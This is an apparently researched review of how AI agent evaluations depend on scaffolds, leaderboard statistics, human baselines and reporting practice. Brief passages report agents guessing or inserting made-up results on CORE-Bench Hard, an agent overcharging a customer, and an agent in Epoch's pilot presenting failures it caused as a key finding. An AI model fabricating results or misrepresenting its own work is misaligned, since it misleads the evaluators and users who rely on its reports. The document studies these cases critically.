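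The public figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. However, any group taken from the top of a ranking will have a narrow range. Other examples come from developers describing improvements to their own agents, and developers are less likely to write up changes that fail. One entry has a final score but no starting score. The researchers acknowledge that the public scaffolds came from teams with different engineering budgets and differ in many ways at once.

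One example suggests that changing the scaffold can greatly change scores without changing how the models rank. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general scaffold, but Sonnet led by 22 points with both scaffolds.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which matters more. They ran five open-weight models in five released scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks with three runs each. They write each average score as

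score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

and then calculate how much of the variation comes from each term. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on every kind of task.

Only about half of the 12% interaction is likely to be real, because with five models, five scaffolds and three runs, this much variation between runs would produce an apparent interaction of about 6% by chance.

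Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the calculation and record-search tasks, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On questions the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. In one scaffold, the Qwen agent ran out of time in 50 of its 96 calculation runs. Extra time can close such a gap, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

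The two experiments are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared models of quite different ability in scaffolds that people use, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared similar models in deliberately different scaffolds. The choice of models matters even within the medical study. On the record-search tasks, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three in Wang and colleagues' main table. The ratio depends on the models and scaffolds tested, so a buyer should calculate it for the ones they could realistically choose.

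### The same scaffold for all models or the best for each

A fixed-scaffold comparison runs every model in the same scaffold, while a best-scaffold comparison runs each model in the scaffold that suits it best. Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions show how much the two comparisons can differ. The table gives success rates in percent and leaves out the Opus attempts that the software fault disrupted.

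| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76 | 69 | 56 |
| Planner, actor and rater | 78 | 75 | 84 |
| Plan, then execute | 82 | 86 | 82 |

A different model leads on each scaffold. The models are 20 points apart with ReAct but only four points apart when each uses its best scaffold. Many of the smaller leads could be due to chance, and Opus would lose its lead if the disrupted attempts counted as failures.

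A developer choosing a model for an existing scaffold needs a fixed-scaffold comparison, preferably in that scaffold, because results from another may not carry over. Starace's figures are a specific reason to be cautious about rankings from a single scaffold, although leaderboards with many more agents are a better test of how often rankings change. A buyer of finished products needs a best-scaffold comparison, since they will get each model in the scaffold its developer recommends. So does someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker would look for the scaffold that works best.

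Comparisons that use the best scaffold for each model are easy to bias. A developer who tries 20 scaffolds is more likely to find a good one, or get a lucky score, than a developer who tries two. Each model should therefore get the same amount of tuning, and the evaluator should choose its scaffold and run budget on tasks separate from the ones being reported.

A fixed scaffold can favor the model it was designed for, or leave the models so little to do that their results look alike. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark. The agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest, but the standard scaffold handled the failed requests, the duplicates and the submission. Seven models, from Claude Fable 5 to the much older Llama 3.3 70B, submitted identical files in all five runs of one task.

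When the models had to do this work themselves, their scores on that task ranged from 0 to 1. Llama scored 0, but it retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, so it failed mostly because it had trouble submitting the results. The seven identical files can't show which model handles an unreliable service better, but a company that will use the standard scaffold anyway can conclude from them that it can buy the cheapest model.

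## Statistical analyses of public leaderboards

Starace's experiment compared five models in three scaffolds on one benchmark. A public leaderboard can hold results for dozens of models on several benchmarks, and researchers can analyze them without paying for new runs. But many combinations of model and scaffold are missing, often because they cost too much to run, so the entries are rarely easy to compare.

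### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built a leaderboard for this kind of analysis. Their paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, coding, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Every agent connects to the same testing software through one short function, which receives a task and returns an answer. The software can give each task its own container or virtual machine. It records every model call, labels it with the task, and calculates the cost from the number of tokens and the prices on September 24, 2025. Anyone can recalculate the costs when prices change, as they did when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. The transcripts are public and contain about 2.5 billion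 tokens. The leaderboard doesn't compare speed, because running hundreds of tasks at once distorts the timings.

On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, two agents scored similarly, but one cost about nine times as much as the other. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold solved 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold solved 40.0% for $1,577.

More reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but its tables show at least three ties, so accuracy fell in at most half of the comparisons. Most results also come from single runs, because repeats were too expensive. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's drop from 51% to 42% on CORE-Bench Hard is a difference of four tasks out of 45. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.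 The results are therefore fair evidence that a little more reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but weak evidence that it lowers it.

Kapoor and colleagues also had GPT-5 search transcripts from four benchmarks for behavior that the scores don't reflect. In one airline run, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to rerun the code behind a published paper, some agents guessed the results or inserted made-up numbers into the code. On AssistantBench, where agents use the web to answer time-consuming questions, they came across the published answer in eight cases. Not all of these were cheating, since in the three cases the paper describes in detail, the agent either carried on without the answer or went to check it elsewhere.

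The transcripts are less helpful for explaining failures. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 67% of the failed AssistantBench runs that the researchers analyzed, but also in 45% of the successful ones. The researchers say they can't tell whether fixing a particular error would have made the run succeed.

### Signal and error in a ranking

Generalizability theory is a method for measuring how much a ranking depends on the conditions of the test. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. Suppose a school ranks students by their essays, and several teachers grade every student. The ranking can change if a teacher likes some students' style or if an essay topic suits some students better than others, but not if a teacher takes five points off everyone.

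In an agent evaluation, the models are like the students, the scaffolds like the teachers and the tasks like the essay topics. An analyst first chooses what to rank. Differences that would persist under other conditions of the same kind are signal, and anything else that can change the order is error. Then

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

Reliability compares the uncertainty in the scores with the differences between the models, whereas a standard error measures only the uncertainty. A reliability of 0.64 means that if two teams tested the same models with their own selections of scaffolds and tasks, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.64.

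*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that the same variation can be signal for one decision and error for another. On Online Mind2Web, OpenAI's o3 scored 39.0% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 28.3% in SeeAct, but 29.0% to Claude's 38.3% in Browser-Use. Each gap is more than twice its standard error. Claude's strong result in Browser-Use is useful to a buyer choosing a complete agent. Someone choosing a model for a new scaffold learns little from either result, since the two models' averages are less than a point apart.

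### A worked example

For a ranking of models, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + R/(s × t))

M is the variance between models. MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which measures how much some models gain from particular scaffolds, and MT is the model-by-task equivalent. R is the residual, the chance variation in a single result. There are s scaffolds and t tasks. The variances are on the log-odds scale that mixed models use, where the standard residual for a pass/fail result is π²/3, or about 3.29.

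Suppose M is 1, MS is 1 and MT is 2. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks,

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 2/50 + 3.29/100) = 1/1.573 = 0.64

Most of the error comes from the scaffolds, and adding tasks can't reduce that part. With unlimited tasks, the reliability rises only to 1/1.5, or 0.67. Using four scaffolds with 50 tasks each raises it to 0.77.

Going from two scaffolds to four also doubles the number of runs, so a fairer comparison keeps that number fixed. The table shows different ways to divide 100 runs per model.

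| Scaffolds | Tasks | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.67 |

Four scaffolds give most of the benefit, and using 20 leaves too few tasks. The formula doesn't include the work of setting up each scaffold, which is another reason to use only a few.

The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete agents. Differences between scaffolds are then part of the signal, and only the choice of tasks and chance in the results add error. If the scaffolds' own variance is 1 and the scaffold-by-task variance is 2, the reliability with 50 tasks is

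(1 + 1 + 1) / (3 + (2 + 2 + 3.29)/50) = 0.95

The same runs therefore support a ranking of agents much better than a ranking of models.

### Results from 22 benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this method to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Of these runs, 29,923 came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model. The rest came from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks, which had too few tasks per benchmark for separate estimates.

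The table gives their reliability estimates for the nine main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
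| USACO | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Rankings of complete agents were reliable on every benchmark (0.94 to 0.99), while the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on the airline tasks. The two benchmarks with the most tasks, USACO and Online Mind2Web, would gain almost nothing. CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable model ranking, although it has only 45 tasks.

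Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (interval 0.63 to 0.95) and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (0.00 to 0.58). The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the scaffold almost certainly affects the ranking more on Online Mind2Web than on CORE-Bench Hard.

A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score. The pooled analysis of all nine benchmarks gave an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model. Two scaffolds with equal scores may therefore suit different tasks.

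A leaderboard can rank models reliably even if their scores are unreliable. A scaffold that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can push all of them past a safety threshold or a buyer's minimum standard. In the worked example, counting a scaffold variance of 1 as error would lower the reliability from 0.64 to 0.48, even before accounting for differences in task difficulty. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that score reliability was close to zero on several.

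On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold, especially after the leaderboard's team corrected some grading errors by hand, according to the website of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

### Tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks

The best use of the next thousand runs depends on what the ranking is for. A shop choosing between complete agents for its returns desk should mostly add tasks like the requests it receives, because more tasks reduce every source of error in that comparison. In the worked example, the reliability for complete agents would be 0.80 with ten tasks and 0.95 with 50. A developer who wants the best model for a scaffold that doesn't exist yet should test the candidate models in several scaffolds.

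Someone who wants to know which model is best at agent work in general also has to consider benchmarks. A model that does well only on web browsing has an advantage that may not carry over to coding, so for this purpose the advantage is error. The estimates by Hardy and colleagues for the nine benchmarks together correspond to variances of about 0.61 between models, 0.27 for model by benchmark, 0.13 for model by scaffold, and 0.30 for the combination of all three. With one scaffold and a great many tasks, the reliability is

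one benchmark: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

nine benchmarks: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/9 + 0.13 + 0.30/9) = 0.76

These figures are close to the paper's own projections of 0.44 and 0.75 for the same total number of tasks. By the same calculation, a second scaffold on all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability to about 0.85. This estimate is uncertain because the model-by-scaffold variance could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.37.

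Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running the full leaderboard costs more than $47,000, while Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. They also drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times, and compared each ranking with the full one. The same model came first in 83% of the draws, and models moved by an average of four places. A small sample is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that perform similarly.

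As an outside check, they compared two rankings of the models with results on four other benchmarks. One ranking used each model's plain average score on the leaderboard. The other used the model effect from the pooled analysis, which adjusts for the scaffolds and tasks each model happened to get. The adjusted ranking agreed better with all four benchmarks. On average, it put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the other benchmark did, compared with about 73% for the plain average. However, three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, and none of the improvements was statistically conclusive.

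### Gaps in the data

Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models were run in 14 combinations with two scaffolds, so only one model was tested with both. The estimate of 0.38 for that benchmark therefore depends heavily on the analysis's assumptions.

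For SWE-bench Verified Mini, Hardy and colleagues count 24 models and 26 combinations of model and scaffold, which means that two models ran in both scaffolds. The tables in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* show 13 that did. If the data list some models under two names, the analysis would treat them as different models and lose most of the information about scaffolds. The airline data also include the scaffold whose file of worked examples contained test tasks, although the leaderboard's team had excluded that scaffold.

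Few combinations of model, scaffold and task have repeat runs, so the analysis can't separate luck from a real tendency of a particular combination to succeed. Both go into the residual, which is acceptable for estimating the reliability of a ranking.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the worked example were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, reliability would fall from 0.64 to 0.30 on the same tasks and scaffolds. A benchmark can therefore become less reliable solely because models have come to perform more similarly. This may already affect the pooled results, since removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered their reliability more than removing any other benchmark did. Now that Opus 4.5 has solved CORE-Bench Hard, it will probably not separate newer models well.

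A benchmark can rank models reliably and still measure the wrong thing. CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable model ranking of the nine benchmarks, but it is also one of those where Kapoor and colleagues caught agents guessing results that they were supposed to reproduce. A model that guesses well on every task and in every scaffold would rank high repeatedly, and only the transcripts could show that it didn't do the work.

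### Leaderboards and controlled experiments

Only a controlled experiment can show what happens when a developer replaces one scaffold with another, but a leaderboard analysis can show which benchmarks are worth running that experiment on. A team that can run it on only one benchmark would probably learn more from Online Mind2Web than from CORE-Bench Hard, where the ranking changes much less between scaffolds.

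Researchers can also use the leaderboard to choose experiments. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library. Most of the OpenAI models did better in SeeAct and the Claude models in Browser-Use, but the scaffolds also differ in their instructions and other details. Running both groups of models in the same scaffold, with and without screenshots, could show whether screenshots explain the reversal.

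## Comparisons with human workers

Evaluators need a human baseline to find out whether the best agent on a leaderboard does the work as well as the people who do it now, because the leaderboard can only show how agents compare with each other.

### What a human baseline adds

A success rate has an arbitrary scale because it depends on how hard the developers made the tasks. If τ-bench's developers added 115 simple requests to the 115 retail tasks and GPT-4o solved 99% of the new ones, its overall score would rise from 61% to 80% without any change in the agent. A human clerk's score on the longer test would show how easy the test had become.

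A human baseline can also reveal problems with the tasks themselves. When competent people with enough time keep failing a task, its instructions or answer key may be faulty.

An agent and a clerk with the same average may still solve different requests. If each solves 60% of the requests, they may fail the same 40%, or each may solve everything the other fails. A firm that wants to divide the work between them needs their results on each request.

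### Conditions that change the baseline

A human baseline depends on at least six choices.

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | A new clerk and an experienced one may score very differently |
| How many people | With one or two people per task, much depends on who they happen to be |
| How long they have | Extra time can help people and agents by different amounts |
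| Which tools they have | A person with an AI assistant may do much better than one without |
| How they are paid | A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, and a bonus for correct work rewards checking it |
| Whether failed attempts count | Leaving out people who gave up makes the task look easier |

The agent's conditions matter just as much. In 2024 Si and colleagues had experts rate research ideas without knowing who had produced them, and the AI's ideas scored higher for novelty than the researchers'. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the AI's side used extensive sampling and retrieval, while each researcher contributed one idea. The result is a fair comparison of those two procedures, but it doesn't show that a model's typical idea is more novel than a researcher's.

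Some benchmarks compare agents with past human results. MLE-bench uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and an agent earns a medal if its score would have reached the medal threshold on the original leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, earned a medal in 16.9% of its 24-hour attempts. Its chance of earning at least one medal in a competition rose to 34.1% with eight attempts. The human competitors usually had weeks or months and could submit many times, so neither figure is a comparison under equal conditions. The medal thresholds are also approximate, because the developers had to build many of the test sets from the original training data.

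### RE-Bench and the time allowed

In RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. The benchmark has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program for a graphics processor run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR scaled the scores so that the starting code earned 0 and METR's reference solution earned 1.

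The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a total of two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. A reader who saw only the two-hour or only the 32-hour result would not know that the ranking depended on the time allowed.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped them most when time was short. The experts gained more from extra time, probably because they spent much of the first two hours learning the problem.

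The 32-hour figure, however, is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of one expert working for 32 hours. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, even though nobody learned from earlier attempts. The agents' totals also combined shorter attempts, so both sides benefited from selection. The result describes a team that can pick its best solution. A single expert working for four days might do better by building on the first day's work, or worse by pursuing a bad idea for too long.

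The ratios are out of date because the agents used models from 2024. The experiment still gives a good reason to plot a capability curve for people as well as for agents.

### How METR turns human times into a scale

METR's time horizon uses people to measure the length of tasks instead of competing with them for a score. People attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

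log( p/(1 − p) ) = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose the 50% horizon h is four hours. If β is 1, with natural logarithms, the odds of success on a task of length t are h/t. The odds on a one-hour task are then four to one, an 80% chance of success, so the 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

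Any error in the human times carries over to the horizon, so doubling every task's time would double every horizon. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. If that ratio held for all tasks, an agent with a four-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 13 to 48 minutes based on the maintainers' times. The contractors' times are a better guide for a company that would hire an outsider, while the maintainers' times are a better guide for a team that knows its code.

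Counting only successful attempts also understates the human time needed per solution when some people fail. Suppose three people solve a task in two, three and four hours, and two others give up after eight hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. An employer who paid all five would pay for 25 hours to get three solutions, or 8.3 hours per solution. A report on time horizons should therefore give the share of people who failed.

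The agent's token budget changes the horizon too, as it did on AISI's hacking exercises.

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, with more long ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scale still greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Benchmark developers need tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

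The objection is strong against reading a four-hour horizon as the ability to do any four-hour job. It is weaker as evidence about the rate of progress, because it covers only a few months. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the measurements will understate the agents' progress.

### People with AI help in AppSci-Bench

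*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build an agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's systems, then writes and tests the agent. The benchmark then scores the agent on new cases. Across seven tasks, the agents' jobs range from checking supplier invoices to answering airline customers.

Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could question the simulated user and use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison builds came from the same model running in the benchmark's own scaffold, with a limit of three hours and 40 main turns. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

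| Task | First person | Second person | Agent, average of three builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer database | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

How the agent compares with humans depends on which human attempts serve as the baseline. The agent averages 0.54 over the seven tasks, which is below the average of the better human attempt at each task (0.66), above the average of the weaker attempt (0.49), and about level with the average of all 14 attempts (0.58).

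Even the comparison with all 14 attempts is inconclusive. Judging by the variation between attempts, the gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap also comes almost entirely from the invoices, since people and the agent both average 0.51 on the other six tasks.

The agent's figures cover only successful builds, whereas the benchmark's main score counts unusable builds as zero. An employer who has to discard some builds would get less from the agent than the table suggests.

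Allowing AI help was reasonable, since many applied scientists now work that way, but it changes what the comparison measures. Both sides used Opus 4.8, but the human side had a person working with Claude Code, while the other side had a different scaffold and no person. Isolating the person's contribution would require comparing the human side's attempts with Opus 4.8 working alone in Claude Code. Srivastava and colleagues produced builds that way for another experiment but did not use them in the human comparison.

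The human baseline also helps explain the low scores on compliance review. Both people obtained every requirement from the simulated user but scored only 0.66 and 0.43. In a separate check, a model judged that only 28 of the 50 answers in the key followed from the policy documents. The model can make mistakes, but the human scores are further reason to suspect the key. Without the human scores, a developer might have attributed the agent's score of 0.35 to poor reasoning alone.

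### Epoch's standard for its own staff

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results with the checklist they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the agent.

In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The missing items can also be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

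*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, held in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so whether they match the human alternative on that task depends on whether Epoch would otherwise use an employee or a contractor.

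Employers can use this kind of test to answer their question directly, but it compares agents with an expected standard rather than a measured human baseline, and employees sometimes fall short of what their managers expect. If Epoch's staff averaged 90% on the same checklist, Fable 5.2 would be eight points behind them, though 18 points below a perfect score. Epoch could measure the human baseline by mixing some employees' work with the agents' and hiding the names from the graders.

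The choice of tasks also lowers the results. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense in a test of what agents still can't do, but an estimate of how much of Epoch's work agents can do should count the task as a success.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an agent's work on each freelance project with what one paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. A second, equally skilled professional doing the same projects would score about 50% if the evaluators never called a tie, and higher if they did. An agent could therefore match professionals with a rate below 100%, and the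 index would be easier to interpret with a second professional's score beside it.

### The case for reporting no human baseline

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) deliberately report no human baseline in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. To pass, the workbook must give the right answers and meet nearly all of up to 125 other criteria, such as stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

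Their first reason is that the standard is what the work requires, whether or not a particular group of people meets it. The second is that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. There is no canonical set of conditions, and different ones could give very different rates. Testing people under even one set would require several qualified modelers per task, which is expensive.

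The first reason is sound if the only claim is that most of the workbooks are unacceptable. A bank that needs a correct model can reject a faulty one without knowing how many analysts would have made the same mistake.

Conditions don't have to be canonical to support a specific claim, so the second reason proves less than it seems to. Suppose five modelers with three to five years' experience passed 40% of the tasks, with ten hours per task and no review. That result would hold for those modelers under those conditions, and a firm with similar staff could use it. If a review raised the rate to 70%, the firm would also learn how much review helps. The objection does rule out calling an agent "human-level" without saying which humans and under what conditions.

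Poeltl and colleagues estimate how long each task would take a modeler with at least three years' experience, up to 33 hours for the hardest. These estimates give some sense of difficulty, but they don't show how often such a modeler would pass. For every criterion that a model judges, the researchers also had a reference workbook, edited where necessary, that met it. This shows that people can meet each criterion, but not how often they would meet nearly all of them in one workbook before a deadline.

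Cost is a more serious obstacle, though a baseline doesn't need to cover every task. Twenty tasks of nine hours each, with three modelers per task, would take 540 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $54,000, slightly less than the $57,000 or more the researchers spent running the agents.

### What to report about a human baseline

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and proposed a checklist in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Evaluators should define the population that the baseline represents, then report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and their qualifications, training and pay. People and models should get the same test items and comparable instructions, and evaluators should explain any differences. The checklist also covers quality control and the uncertainty of the human score.

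McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They cite Wei and colleagues on reports that call a model "above human average" without defining the people's level of expertise. That can matter a great deal in a risk assessment, because outperforming first-year students is much less alarming than outperforming specialists. STREAM asks for three things if the evaluator used a human baseline:

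- who the people were and how the evaluator recruited them
- their performance statistics, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the evaluator elicited their performance, which would include time, tools and incentives

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison. MBABench-2.0 meets both requirements with its argument about conditions and its estimated build times, but readers still can't tell how a professional would score. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

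Neither checklist makes it easy to see whether the humans and agents had equal resources. Printing their conditions side by side would fix this. For AppSci-Bench, the human column would list two people and a soft four-hour limit, and the agent column would list three successful builds and a fixed three-hour limit.

### Process metrics for people

Evaluators usually record how well people did and how long they took, but seldom how they worked. AppSci-Bench is an exception. Each task has a list of requirements that the simulated user reveals only when asked, and people obtained 83% of them on average. Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure, obtained 65%, and Opus 4.8 obtained 59%.

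Judging by the transcripts, this may be because people went back to the user throughout the work, typically with more than 20 messages per attempt, while the agents tended to ask their questions first and then build. A developer could therefore try prompting the agent to ask again after its first tests, though this might not raise the score much. With all the models taken together, builds that obtained more requirements scored higher, but mostly because stronger models both asked more and built better agents. One person also needed only five messages to obtain 92% of the invoice requirements and score 0.99.

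The audits of τ-bench don't include a comparison with human workers. Cao and colleagues found a violation in 27% of GPT-5's successful retail runs, but nobody has measured how often human clerks complete a sale or refund correctly but misquote the policy or skip a confirmation. If clerks do so in 5% of their successes, the agent is much worse, but if they do so in 40%, replacing them might reduce violations. The shop owner can't tell which is true from a human success rate, and it would be unfair to apply a gate to the agent's successes but not to the clerks'.

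Many service desks record their calls and chats, so the data may exist. The same judge would have to apply the same rules to the human and agent transcripts, with names and other clues to the author removed. Researchers would also need to check the judge's error rate separately on each set, because a model that reads an agent's orderly messages accurately may misread a clerk's abbreviations.

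## Reporting standards, current practice and a worked report

A comparison between clerks and an agent helps other employers only if the report describes how both were tested. Most published agent evaluations leave out much of this information, and researchers usually give expense as the reason.

### What published evaluations leave out

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the scientific literature on 100 fruit-fly genes and record what each gene does. Its appendix lists five influential agent benchmarks whose papers gave success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. *FLYAOC* attributes the omission to the cost of long runs with paid models.

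Expense is a weaker reason to omit intervals than to omit repeated runs, because an evaluator who has run each task once can calculate an interval for the average score on similar tasks without paying for another run. Zhang, Mei and colleagues did this with a bootstrap over genes, and they warn that their intervals don't cover the variation between repeated runs. In one scaffold, GPT-5-mini had an average score of 56.5% (±3.4 points) at $0.40 per gene, and GPT-5 had 57.3% (±5.8) at $5.89. With the intervals, a reader can see that GPT-5 cost almost 15 times as much for no clear gain. Running all 100 genes five times would cost about $200 with GPT-5-mini and about $7,900 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

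*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scored ten popular benchmarks against its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 13 items on reporting. No benchmark satisfied all 13. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, six gave a human or other non-AI baseline, and only GAIA gave a result for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

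Testing a trivial agent costs almost nothing and can reveal a serious fault in a benchmark. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than an agent running GPT-4o, because the correct response to many requests is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. Repeated runs wouldn't expose the problem, because the do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time and its pass^k is 38% for any k.

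The checklist scores describe the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on the results that developers and others publish later. In *Evaluation Cards*, they collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, then checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the settings needed to rerun it. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and its limits, and found neither for any result.

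Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators did. Both had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained about 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures may understate disclosure. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and standard testing software, so it could miss a token limit that a developer mentions only in the text of a report. But because the records contain no limits, nobody can use them to check whether two agents had the same run budget.

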